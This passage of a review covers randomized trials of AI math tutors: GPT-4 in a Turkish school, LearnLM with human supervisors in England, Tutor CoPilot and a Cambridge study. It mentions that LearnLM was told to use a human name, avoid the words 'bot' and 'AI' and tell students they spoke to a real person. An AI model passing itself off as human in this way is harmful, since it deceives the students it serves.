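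Teachers supplied the rest of the prompt, which applied only to the problem at hand. For the parallel line problem, it contained the answer in two forms and the four steps leading to it. If the student hadn't started, the model was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student gave the slope as 2, by taking the number in front of x without rearranging the equation into the form y = mx + b, the model was to warn them that the equation wasn't in that form. If the student said that the line must look like 2x − 3y + c = 0, the model was to agree and leave them to find c.

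These notes resemble the hand-written rules in Andes, the older physics tutor, but GPT-4 had to infer from the student's message which note applied. The notes also took work to prepare. Özge Kabakcı, one of the paper's authors and a former head of the school's mathematics department, led the writing of the materials, which included 57 practice problems.

### Practice scores and exam scores

The table shows the main results, converted to points out of 100. The figure for each of the two AI groups is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's version of GPT-4, after adjusting for earlier grades, teachers, graders and other differences.

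| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI for two groups | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI for anyone | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Bastani and colleagues report these results as relative changes rather than differences in points. GPT Base raised the practice average of 28.4 by 13.7 points, or 48 percent, and GPT Tutor raised it by 36.1 points, or 127 percent. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 5.4 points, or 17 percent, below the control average of 32.1.

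The same loss in points is a larger percentage when the starting score is low. The problems were hard, some from university entrance exams, and the control group earned less than a third of the points. If the group had averaged 80, a loss of 5.4 points would have been only a 7 percent drop. On an exam with four equally weighted problems, 5.4 points is about a fifth of one problem.

Contractor and Reyes convert the loss to an effect size of −0.19, which would move a student from the middle of the control group to about the 42nd percentile. That is a noticeable loss from a short period of practice, as GPT Base students averaged 15.5 minutes between their first and last messages in a session.

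The size of the loss depends on the analysis. The main estimate is compatible with a loss of about 1 to 10 points. The researchers had committed before the trial to a simpler comparison of averages, which showed a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11 percent. That loss rose to 6.9 points when they included students who hadn't completed the background survey. GPT Base students did worse than the control group in every analysis, so the direction of the result is more certain than the 17 percent figure.

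Students who used GPT Tutor scored an estimated 0.4 points lower on the exam than the control group, with a plausible range from 3 points lower to 2 points higher.

The researchers found no clear sign that the harm fell mainly on weaker students. During practice, both versions narrowed the spread of scores within classes, but on the exam the spread was about the same as in the control group.

### What students thought they had learned

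A short survey after each exam asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base students scored lower than the control group but didn't rate their learning or performance lower. GPT Tutor students thought they had done better than the control group, although they hadn't. They also rated the practice period as more useful than the control group did.

Students also said how many minutes of the exam they would give up for AI help. GPT Base students offered about two minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor students offered nearly four minutes more. A school that judged the two versions by asking students would have missed the harm from GPT Base and overestimated the benefit of GPT Tutor.

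### The evidence that students used GPT Base as a crutch

Bastani and colleagues argue that students used GPT Base as a "crutch," taking answers from it and so missing the practice that would have prepared them for the exam. This is harmful cognitive offloading, and the chat records provide some evidence for their explanation.

The team sorted students' first messages about each problem by type. In GPT Base, students most often pasted in the question or asked for the answer, with messages such as "give me the answer." These two types made up 49 to 68 percent of first messages, depending on the session. Requests for help, such as "can u solve this question," made up 8 to 15 percent, and some of those were really requests for a solution.

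GPT Tutor students also began by pasting in questions, but by the fourth session their most common first message was an attempt at an answer, such as "is f(0) = 6." They sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes (13 percent) longer with the tool in each session.

The change is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT Tutor made students more curious. They may have stopped asking for answers because they never got any. Another common opening was a stock sentence asking for help in figuring out the problem. The researchers label it a template, so we may learn little from it about what a student was thinking. We also can't use the messages to prove that asking for answers lowered exam scores, because students chose how to use the chatbot.

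GPT-4's mistakes are a second piece of evidence. The researchers typed "What is the answer?" into GPT Base ten times for each practice problem. Only 51 percent of the replies were correct, while 42 percent used a wrong method and 8 percent used a sound method but made an arithmetic error.

GPT Base's mistakes affected students' practice scores. Its users scored about 36 points above the control group on a problem it always got right, but about 9 points below on one where it always used a wrong method. Arithmetic errors lowered scores at least as much, although high school students should find them easier to catch than a wrong method. The simplest explanation is that many students copied GPT Base's answers without checking them.

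### Could the wrong answers have done the harm?

If GPT-4 was wrong half the time, students may have done badly on the exam because it taught them wrong methods. If so, the harm should be greatest on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 got wrong. Bastani and colleagues tested this and found only a small difference. GPT Base students' exam scores relative to the control group were an estimated 2.9 points lower when GPT-4 always used a wrong method on the practice version than when it never did, and this difference could easily be chance. They concluded that students did badly mainly because they had used GPT-4 as a crutch.

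Their numbers make the other explanation more plausible than that suggests. The same calculation estimates that a chatbot that never makes a mistake would cause a loss of 3.5 points. That loss could also be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 2. Applying the remaining estimates to GPT-4's actual error rates adds roughly another 2 points to the loss, bringing the total close to the 5.4 in the main result. The best guess from these figures is that about two-thirds of the harm would have remained with perfect answers, but this is very uncertain.

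GPT Tutor's results are another reason to doubt that GPT Base's error rates isolate the effect of wrong answers. GPT Tutor's prompt contained the correct solutions, so GPT-4's usual mistakes shouldn't have misled its users. Yet their exam scores also varied with how often GPT Base got the matching practice problem wrong. The error rates must partly reflect something else about the problems, such as their topic or difficulty.

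GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in that it withheld full solutions and had correct ones to work from. The trial can't show which difference protected students. Testing that would have required another group of classes with a chatbot that gave full solutions that were always correct.

### Correct answers on request

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came close to testing that missing condition, although their participants were U.S. adults recruited online. One group solved fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solution to each problem, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get it immediately. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

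In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 percent of the final problems and the control group 74 percent. Part of that gap may be an artifact of how the researchers screened participants. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were weak at fractions could pass that screen by asking the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short pretest taken without AI. Among the remaining 585 people, the AI group solved 71 percent and the control group 77 percent, an effect size of −0.20.

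That is almost exactly the size of the loss in Turkey, and no wrong answers were involved. It is the best evidence that mistakes don't fully explain the Turkish result.

The adults and the Turkish students may still have done worse for different reasons. The adults had learned fractions years earlier and could hardly have forgotten them in 15 minutes, but some seem to have stopped trying. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20 percent of the final problems and the control group 11 percent, and nobody's pay depended on correct answers. In the second, the AI group skipped 10 percent and the control group 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The Turkish students had a grade at stake and were practicing material that many of them hadn't mastered, so they probably did worse more from lack of practice than from lack of effort.

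Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI. The 61 percent who mainly wanted answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. That fits the crutch explanation. But people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89 percent, well above the control group, who didn't use it either. This is probably because people who ignored the AI were better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the pretest. Such differences may also partly explain the gap between those who wanted answers and those who asked for hints.

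### The same chatbot with a current model

Today's leading models would rarely get the Turkish practice problems wrong. Judging by the problems that GPT-4 reliably solved, a plain chatbot running a current model would raise practice scores to about 65, as high as GPT Tutor did. A teacher collecting the work would then see fewer strange wrong answers, and so have even less warning that students couldn't do it alone.

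Accurate solutions should remove any harm caused by wrong methods, and they might also help students who read them, because a correct solution can serve as a worked example. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, found gains of 17 percent among those who received hints written by ChatGPT while practicing mathematics, compared with 1.85 percent among those who had no help. But accuracy doesn't give more practice to students who want only the last line of a solution.

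There is little direct evidence on whether better models change how much students learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools many experiments, found no reliable difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, although ChatGPT-4 is better at reasoning. It suggests that the tasks in those studies rarely needed the extra ability. Both versions are now old, and the hardest Turkish problems clearly did need that ability.

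### What the guardrails did and didn't do

Students with GPT Tutor learned about as much as the control group, which had only books and notes. They scored more than twice as high in practice but no higher on the exam. The tool gave them a lot of help during practice. It could suggest the next step, and it told students whether an answer was right, so a patient student could keep submitting answers until one worked.

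Whether that counts as a success depends on what students would otherwise have done. Compared with practicing from a textbook, GPT Tutor added laptops and many hours of preparation with no measurable benefit on the exam. Students who used it did score about 5 points higher than those who used a plain chatbot, an effect of 0.18 standard deviations by Contractor and Reyes's calculation. For homework, the plain chatbot is often the more realistic comparison, because many students now have one on their phones.

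Summaries of the experiment tend to omit the difference between the two AI groups. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that students in the experiment who studied mathematics with AI learned less than students who practiced without it, but this is true of only one of the AI groups.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, also objects to the opposite misreading, that even a well-designed AI tutor can't improve results. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) describes this as a common mistake. Sungu said that the team had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering." That is a fair defense, but the data would be hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 2 points on the exam from this particular tool.

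Sungu also said he hadn't expected AI to harm learning. Researchers who set out to show harm might be tempted to keep analyzing the data until they found it, but this team had registered its main comparison in advance.

The trial also covered only one subject in one school, at a time when chatbots were new to students. More than three-quarters of the students had two parents with college degrees, and 62 percent had private tutors, so the result may not carry over to students with less support at home. Students took each exam right after practice, so nobody knows whether the gap would have grown or faded by the end of the semester.

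### Later trials, in mathematics and elsewhere

Experiments with other guarded tools suggest that they may fail to raise test scores partly because good help takes time. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 people an hour to practice calculus. One group wrote explanations in their own words and received AI feedback on them, another chose explanations from a menu, and the third wrote none. The first group completed far fewer problems, and all three did about equally well on the test afterwards. But the first group wrote better explanations on one type of transfer problem, a difference that wouldn't have shown up on a test graded only on answers.

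*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a much larger experiment, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County Schools. All of them practiced on a mathematics program called NUMI, and a randomly selected group also had AI support. The students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they were more accurate on the ones they attempted.

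Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, studied 148 university students learning to write proofs. The AI system they tested had a chatbot for questions and a separate tutor that reviewed students' own proofs. Access to the system raised homework scores. Given the Turkish practice scores, that isn't much evidence of learning. Students who used the proof reviewer frequently tended to score higher on the final exam, and they had to write a proof before the reviewer could comment on it. But students chose how often to use it, so their exam scores may reflect their diligence.

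Outside mathematics, the results for guardrails are mixed. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI. In four of them, steering people away from ready-made answers raised later test scores. The two exceptions were at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Nottingham. In Munich, programming students learned no more with a guarded tutor than with ordinary ChatGPT, and neither group outperformed students without AI. In Nottingham, written advice on using ChatGPT to learn Esperanto led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores. Students can ignore advice, so it is a weaker guardrail than GPT Tutor's.

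The harm from GPT Base is unusual in research on AI and learning. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomized studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. GPT Base had the lowest of the 24 results that went into the average. Only two of the studies concern mathematics, the Turkish trial and the one with Gemini in Sierra Leone. Several of the others tested medical or dental students on material they had just studied, so the average is a poor predictor of results in a high school algebra class.

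The results may differ partly because the students needed different things from the AI. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's own experiment were new to their topics, so a chatbot's explanations could teach them material they didn't know. The Turkish students had already studied their topic and just watched a teacher review it. They mainly needed to solve problems themselves, and GPT Base made that easy to avoid. A study of 69 children and teenagers learning to program is consistent with this explanation. With an AI that wrote code, they did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but had no detectable advantage on a test without it immediately afterwards.

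Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI users scored lower on exams. The lower scores were concentrated among the AI users who finished their homework fastest, while those who spent as long on it as other students scored just as well. This is what one would expect if the harm comes from skipping the work, but it doesn't prove that slowing down would have helped the faster students, because more diligent students may take longer.

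## England: an AI tutor whose messages human tutors checked

In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi, a British company that runs an online mathematics platform, tested an AI tutor in five UK secondary schools. LearnLM, Google's model for education, drafted messages to students, and an experienced teacher read each one and could change it before it was sent. This was more cautious than the Turkish experiment, in which students read whatever GPT-4 wrote.

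*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports results for 165 students aged 13 to 15. After help from the supervised AI, students got the first question on the next topic right 66 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent after help from a human tutor and 56 percent after a written hint. The AI's lead over human tutors is probably real, but it could be very small, and it reflects the work of both LearnLM and the human tutors who checked its messages.

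### From a wrong answer to the next topic

The classes already used Eedi for about an hour a week. Its lessons are short units of multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option matches a particular misconception. One question asks for the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2. The correct answer is 8 + 8 = 16. A student who chooses 0 has probably worked out 2r² correctly as 8 but taken −4 × −2 to be −8.

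At the start of the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring for all seven weeks. If Leah was in the hints group, she saw a prepared message about the misconception behind her answer. If she was in the tutoring group, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM with a human supervisor. It chose again for every session, so she might chat with a human tutor about one mistake and with LearnLM about the next.

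Leah's screen looked the same either way. The researchers had told students that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM's instructions gave it a human first name and barred the words "bot" and "AI." One of its sample replies to rude students reminded them they were speaking to a real person.

After the hint or the chat, Leah tried the same question again. If she was still wrong, she got two attempts at a new question on the same topic. Then she moved on to the next unit, which built on the previous one. Her answer to the first question in that unit is the trial's best measure of learning. She answered it before getting any new help, although it may have come only minutes after the chat.

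The researchers chose the tutor separately for each session, so they could compare AI and human help for the same students, which makes a small trial more informative. The comparison with hints is less reliable because students who canceled a chat before it began got a hint instead, and the researchers counted those sessions as hints. If students in a hurry canceled more often, the hints would look less effective than they were. Cancellations shouldn't much affect the comparison between AI and human tutors, because students didn't know which they were about to get.

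### How sure is the AI's lead?

The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each kind of help, adjusted for students' earlier performance. The plausible range is in brackets.

| | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4 (63.8–66.9) | 91.2 (88.5–93.6) | 93.0 (90.4–95.3) |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8 (85.7–88.0) | 94.9 (92.6–96.8) | 95.4 (93.1–97.1) |
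| First question of the next unit | 56.2 (54.2–58.2) | 60.7 (55.8–65.4) | 66.2 (61.1–71.2) |

The scores above 90 percent are less impressive than they look because students were retrying a question they had just discussed, sometimes with a tutor who had confirmed the answer. LearnLM's instructions were to end the chat once the student had the right answer, and one of its sample messages sent students back to the lesson to select that answer.

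The AI's lead of 5.5 percentage points on the next unit means one more correct answer for about every 18 tutoring sessions. The estimate is based on 328 AI sessions and 376 human ones, and the plausible range runs from 1.4 points in favor of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favor of the AI.

The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which assign a probability to each possible size of the difference. They estimated a 93.6 percent probability that the AI did better, counting even leads too small to matter to a school.

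A reader of Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* argued that the difference wasn't statistically significant because the ranges for the two groups overlap. Eedi correctly replied that overlapping ranges don't rule out a significant difference. But it also acknowledged that the range for the difference includes zero, so the result would fall short of the usual standard for significance. Eedi left readers to decide whether 93.6 percent was enough. It justifies a larger trial, but is hardly enough to justify choosing an AI tutor over a human one.

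Another reason for caution is that the researchers counted only students who began the next unit on the same day, which left about 70 percent of the AI sessions and 75 percent of the human ones. This gap could be due to chance, but if weaker students more often ran out of time after chatting with the AI, the students counted in the AI group would be slightly stronger.

The AI's lead over written hints is much more certain, at 10.1 points with a range from 4.6 to 15.4. The human tutors' lead over hints was 4.6 points, with a range from just below zero to 9.7. For comparison, students who had needed no help on the previous unit got 69 percent of these questions right.

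### Asking for reasons, or fixing the mistake

All 17 human tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than a decade. Eedi had hoped the AI would do almost as well as they did and was surprised when it did better.

Bibi Groot, one of the leaders of the research, offers an explanation in Eedi's *AI in Education #7*. LearnLM asked students to reflect on their thinking and find their own mistakes, while the human tutors tended to identify the misconception and fix it as fast as possible. A tutor helping Leah might tell her that two negatives multiply to make a positive. She could then correct her answer, but she might learn more by going through her steps and noticing where she got the sign wrong.

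Interviews with five of the tutors give this some support. One said that before the trial she had mainly tried to identify a student's misconception herself, but that LearnLM's drafts included questions about what had made students think their answer was right. Kim, the Brooklyn teacher who tested chatbots with 5/7, never got a question like that from any of them. Another tutor told Eedi that the AI gave the feedback she would like to give if she had more time.

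Students may also have learned more partly because they spent longer on their mistakes. Groot said in The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds* that students had longer conversations with the supervised AI. In a simulation after the trial, with tutors playing the students, supervised AI sessions averaged 5.1 minutes and human tutors' sessions averaged 3.9. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give human tutors the same questions and the same amount of time.

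Groot also gave The 74 a different explanation, that the key to the AI's success was detailed information about what each student had studied and struggled with over the previous 20 weeks. The prompt printed in the paper is much less personal. It contains the question, the student's answer, an explanation of the misconception, the student's year group and a predicted quiz score. It also gives simple directions based on these, such as using brief language with a student who is likely to struggle. If LearnLM received only the information in this prompt, its lead can't have come from long student histories.

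The AI's lead may also have been larger than it looked. Tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and tutoring alone, often on the same day, and three of the five interviewed said they had learned from its drafts. If they then asked better questions when tutoring alone, the results of those sessions would have improved too.

### What the supervisors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 76.4 percent of them unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, usually to remove an emoji. When they edited a message, the typical change was 59 characters, or a few words.

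Tutors most often edited messages because of the pace of the conversation, which was the reason for 44.3 percent of the edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer. One tutor recalled children in this position saying, "Can I go now?" In one case, LearnLM congratulated a student and asked for an explanation in the student's own words. The human tutor replaced the request with the explanation that, after subtracting 3 from p, one has to multiply the whole of p − 3 by 4.

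Another third of the edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and about a fifth changed its tone. Tutors liked to greet students they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

If Groot is right that students learned more because LearnLM made them explain themselves, tutors who cut the questions short with these edits may have reduced the benefit. But without the edits, students who were tired of questions might have stopped paying attention. Liz Cohen of the education group 50CAN told The 74 that frustrated students would give up more readily with an AI tutor, and described her daughter doing so with a mathematics program.

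Tutors found only five factual errors in the drafts. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. In another, it wrote "triangles" in Chinese characters in an English sentence. Tutors looked for errors among the messages that a supervisor had edited, so the count may leave out mistakes that a supervisor had approved. LearnLM still did much better than GPT-4 did in the Turkish trial, where GPT-4 got about half of the problems wrong, but LearnLM had an easier job because it worked from a correct explanation.

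Daisy Christodoulou, an education writer with no ties to either company, writes in No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* that the trial is the best study of an AI tutor she has seen, but she still worries about the tutor's errors. At the trial's error rate, a student who exchanged 50 messages in every mathematics lesson would encounter about 12 errors in a year. When a teacher makes a mistake in class, two or three students will usually raise their hands, but a student alone with a chatbot has to decide whether to trust it.

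### One tutor or two?

Another reader of Eedi's newsletter objected that students with the AI were getting two tutors instead of one, so of course they did better. A commenter on Christodoulou's article objected more precisely that LearnLM's messages went through a revision before students saw them, but the human tutors' messages didn't. On this view, Google and Eedi tested AI-assisted human tutoring, not AI tutoring.

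Eedi hasn't disputed that people were involved, and it announced the trial as a success for "human-in-the-loop" tutoring. The closest it has come to answering the objection is Groot's argument in Mr Barton Maths Podcast's *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*. She says that in practice the alternative to an AI tutor is one tired teacher trying to help 30 students, not an ideal human tutor who knows the child well.

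Groot's argument is a good reason to want AI tutors even if they are somewhat worse than human ones. But the objection remains, because a teacher with 30 students has no time to approve every message, and the trial didn't test how well LearnLM tutors without that approval. The researchers could have tested this with a third group of sessions in which LearnLM wrote to students directly, but they considered supervision necessary for the students' safety.

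Despite the objection, a school that already pays for online tutors can learn from the result that its students would probably do at least as well if the tutors worked from LearnLM's drafts. Tutors sent about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged, so the model wrote most of the words students read. The tutors' contribution may have been small, but it may also have been concentrated in the few moments when a student was about to give up or be misled.

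Supervision is also expensive. In the simulation, tutors working alone could handle 2.3 conversations at once, and those with LearnLM could handle 3.5. But the supervised sessions took longer, so the number completed in an hour rose only from about 35 to 41. The researchers estimated that the cost of a session fell from £1.00 to £0.86. The AI accounted for less than half a penny of that £0.86. The simulation used six tutors playing students, so it is only a rough guide to a real class, but the small saving shows why companies would like to drop the constant checking.

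Groot says that Eedi is moving towards a system in which the AI runs on its own and a person steps in when a conversation goes wrong. This could serve far more students, but it depends on noticing trouble in time. In the trial, a tutor could stop LearnLM from asking a student one question too many, whereas a moderator might join only after the student had become frustrated.

### The larger trial

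Google and Eedi have since run a follow-up that corrects several weaknesses of the first trial. AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes a planned trial of about 1,200 students aged roughly 12 to 15 in ten UK schools, with tutoring from April 13 to June 21, 2026. Eedi's *Launched* reports that the trial had grown to 1,525 students and 12 weeks by its launch.

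Each student stays in one of four groups throughout the trial. One group gets Eedi's usual videos and practice questions, and another gets human tutors working without AI. The other two get an AI tutor. The tutor for one of these groups receives only the current question and the student's mistake. The tutor for the other also receives the student's earlier results, past misconceptions and place in the curriculum, so the trial can test Groot's claim about the value of detailed information.

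The main outcome is the change in students' scores on STAR Maths, Renaissance's standardized test, which adjusts its difficulty to each student's answers. This is a much better measure of learning than one multiple-choice question a few minutes after a chat. Tutors rotate among the groups from day to day so that no one group benefits more from having a good tutor.

A human still checks every AI message in this trial, so the objection about two tutors will apply to its results too. The trial may also miss small differences. The researchers calculated a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI groups, and a 99 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. The chances are somewhat lower when either AI group is compared with the group taught by human tutors, because that group has fewer students.

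A single term may also be too short. In an earlier trial of Eedi's platform with 3,448 students in 20 schools, outside evaluators found no clear benefit after six months. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations after a year, 0.46 after 18 months and about 0.3 after two years. In a second trial, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Eedi says this was because only a third of the teachers in that trial used the platform in class, while most just set homework on it.

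Before the results were in, Groot went on record predicting that the videos and practice questions would come last and that the human tutors would roughly tie with the AI that knew only about the current question. She hoped the AI with students' histories would win. Eedi first promised results for summer 2026, then for the start of the school year, but none appear to be public as of early December.

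Eedi is also taking part in a larger trial during the 2026–27 school year. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a plan to randomly assign about 236 classes, with some 5,900 students, and to look especially at students from low-income families. The trial will also use STAR Maths. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports a study in England whose results favored human tutors.

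### Tutor CoPilot: advice for the human tutor

A year before the Eedi trial, researchers at Stanford University tested the opposite arrangement, in which a human tutor ran the conversation and an AI offered advice. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied tutors at FEV Tutor, a company that taught mathematics to schoolchildren by text chat. The tutors were paid professionals who had worked there for about two years on average, but many relied on stock phrases such as "Incorrect" and "Please try again."

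Tutor CoPilot, which students never saw, added a button to the tutor's screen. When a student made a mistake, the tutor could press the button to see three possible replies, then edit one, ask for new ones or choose a different teaching strategy. The researchers based the suggestions on how experienced teachers reasoned aloud about students' mistakes.

The trial ran from March 27 to May 17, 2024, in nine schools in a large southern U.S. district. It included 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades three to six, all of whom had scored below grade level the previous spring. The researchers randomly assigned the tool to tutors, not to students. Students worked with whichever tutor was available when they logged in, so a child might have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next.

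At the end of a lesson, students took an "exit ticket," a short test that they had to pass before moving on. They passed in 62 percent of sessions with ordinary tutors and 66 percent of sessions with tutors who had the tool. The researchers counted a student who didn't attempt the test as not passing. Among those who did attempt it, the pass rates were 73 and 76 percent.

The gain from the tool shrank as tutors' ratings and experience rose. Among students of the lowest-rated third of tutors, the tool raised the pass rate from 56 to 65 percent, and among students of the least experienced third, from 61 to 68 percent. Students of these tutors then did at least as well as students whose tutors had better ratings or more experience but no tool.

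Tutors with access to the tool usually didn't use it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in about three sessions in ten. The estimate assumes that the tool had no effect in the other sessions. Tutors with access also had extra training in how to use the tool, though all tutors had already learned similar methods for responding to mistakes.

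The researchers also used software to sort more than 350,000 chat messages and look for changes in how tutors taught. Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking about 10 percent more often and gave less generic praise. (Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reports the first change as 10 percentage points, which would be far larger.) Requests for an explanation made up only about 3 percent of tutors' messages, so a 10 percent increase is roughly one extra request in every six sessions. So few extra requests seem unlikely to account for the whole gain. In interviews, tutors also valued the tool's well-phrased explanations, for example of the difference between the mean and the median, although they often had to simplify its language for children.

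Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by students' scores on MAP, a standardized test, at the end of the year. They changed the main measure to exit tickets because most students had seen tutors both with and without the tool, and few had spent much time with the tool. The MAP scores showed no significant gain. The team roughly estimates the benefit of a full year at 0.024 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a group to about the 51st percentile. Students' ratings of their tutors and their confidence in mathematics didn't change detectably either.

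A gain that small might still be good value. Wang and colleagues estimate that the tool costs about $20 per tutor per year, while a coaching program for teachers costs at least $4,800 per teacher. The objection about two tutors does not apply here, because the researchers claim only that human tutors do better with AI advice, which their trial tested directly.

In the Stanford study, Tutor CoPilot did little for highly rated tutors, presumably because they already knew what to say. But LearnLM's drafts seem to have helped the expert tutors in England, who were teachers with ten years' experience, if the 5.5-point lead is real. A possible reason is that LearnLM drafted every reply, whereas tutors had to press a button to get Tutor CoPilot's suggestions, and confident tutors could choose not to.

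Tutor CoPilot's main finding has influenced advice to schools. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Among more than 800 papers, they found only 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect, a count that an update had raised to 52 by November. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) notes that research has grown fastest on AI that students use themselves, rather than on tools for their teachers and tutors.

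## England: AI and human tutors on hard problems in a sixth-form college

In another English experiment, students aged 16 to 18 worked on mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them, with help from a teacher, an AI tutor or a web search. 张 (2026), in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, reported the results for the Chinese news agency Xinhua on December 2. The teacher's students solved the most problems and were the least likely to feel stressed. The AI tutor's students reported more effort than the teacher's students did.

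The students in the new experiment solved their problems while they still had help, so the count measures how well they did with help, not how much they learned. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the LearnLM trial, where students did slightly better after help from a supervised AI than after help from a human tutor.

### Forty minutes of hard questions

Megan Ennion, a doctoral student in education at the University of Cambridge, ran an experiment with about 150 students at a sixth-form college, where students mostly prepare for A levels, the exams that English universities use to choose applicants. Ennion described the design in *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) before analyzing the data.

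Each student received eight questions in two sets, with 20 minutes for each set. Ennion pitched the questions above the level she expected of A-level students and made them gradually harder. The task was voluntary, and students decided how many questions to attempt.

A question of this kind (though not one of hers) might ask for every positive whole number n for which n + 1 divides n² + 7 exactly. A student who tries small numbers soon finds 1, 3 and 7, but could spend the rest of the 20 minutes wondering whether there are any more. A single hint, to write n² + 7 as (n + 1)(n − 1) + 8, may be enough. Then n + 1 must divide 8, so it is 2, 4 or 8, and there are no other answers.

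Ennion randomly assigned the students to one of three sources of help. One group had one-to-one help from a teacher. Another had Tutor Me, a chatbot that is a simplified version of Khan Academy's Khanmigo. Both gave hints and left the student to find the answer. The remaining students had a search engine with its AI features turned off, so they could look up a method but couldn't discuss it with a teacher or chatbot. All the students could use their help as much or as little as they liked.

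Ennion was more interested in how students behave when work gets difficult than in their scores, which are the focus of most trials of AI tutors. This included whether students keep trying and whether they choose hard questions afterwards. Students rated their own effort and the difficulty of the questions, and reported how stressed they felt at the end. The analysis covers the answers of 149 students and 154 completed questionnaires.

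### Solving more problems with a teacher

The teacher's students also reported the largest fall in difficulty between the two sets, even though the second set was meant to be harder. They may have learned an approach in the first 20 minutes that also worked in the next 20. Or the second set may have felt easier because they had got used to working with the teacher, who was still there to help.

A third set of questions, answered without help, would have separated these explanations. Without one, the Turkish trial is a good reason for caution, because GPT Tutor's hints raised practice scores there but not exam scores. A teacher's hints could have the same weakness. The headline of 张's report describes the AI as worse at helping students *master* hard problems, but a count of problems solved with help cannot establish mastery.

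The result may also depend on who the teacher was. Ennion writes that a grant paid for "a human teacher" to support that group. If one person helped all of the roughly 50 students and was unusually good, human tutoring would look better than it usually is. The LearnLM trial had 17 human tutors, so no single tutor could affect its result as much.

### Is more effort better?

After the second set, students with the AI tutor rated their effort significantly higher than the teacher's students did. According to 张, Ennion interprets this to mean that the AI tool seems to help students keep working at a problem. She had expected something like this, having explored in an earlier theoretical paper whether chatbots could give students the confidence to attempt difficult work on their own.

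A less flattering explanation is that the chatbot's students reported more effort mainly because its help was less useful. Suppose a teacher sees a student testing one value of n after another and suggests dividing n² + 7 by n + 1. The student finishes in two minutes and doesn't feel that the question took much effort. A chatbot that asks what the student has noticed might keep the same student working for ten minutes, and the student would then report more effort. The teacher's students solved more problems and found the second set easier, which fits this explanation at least as well as Ennion's.

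The extra effort could still help students later if it was a desirable difficulty, and a test after a week could have shown whether it was. Without that test, it isn't clear that putting in more effort and solving fewer problems is an advantage.

Students' ratings of their own effort are also weak evidence of persistence. Ennion planned to count the questions students attempted as another measure of effort. That would be more convincing, because a student who reports trying hard may have given up after the second question.

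Students can also keep working with a tutor more easily for a forty-minute research session than for a school year. *One Click Away* reports a two-year Tennessee trial in which most students stopped using Khanmigo, but they were younger than Ennion's students, who had agreed to spend a short time on hard questions. Ennion hopes to run a longer study of how AI tutors affect students' habits.

At the end of the session, students chose from a list of hypothetical future questions of varying difficulty. The three groups' choices did not differ significantly, and depended mostly on how much a student had liked hard problems before the session. That doesn't rule out a modest effect. An experiment with about 50 students in each group has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for so short a session. Students also didn't have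 to solve the questions they picked, so choosing harder ones meant no extra work.

### Stress

The groups differed more in stress. After the task, 5.8 percent of students with the teacher said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2 percent of those with the AI tutor and 32 percent of those with web search.

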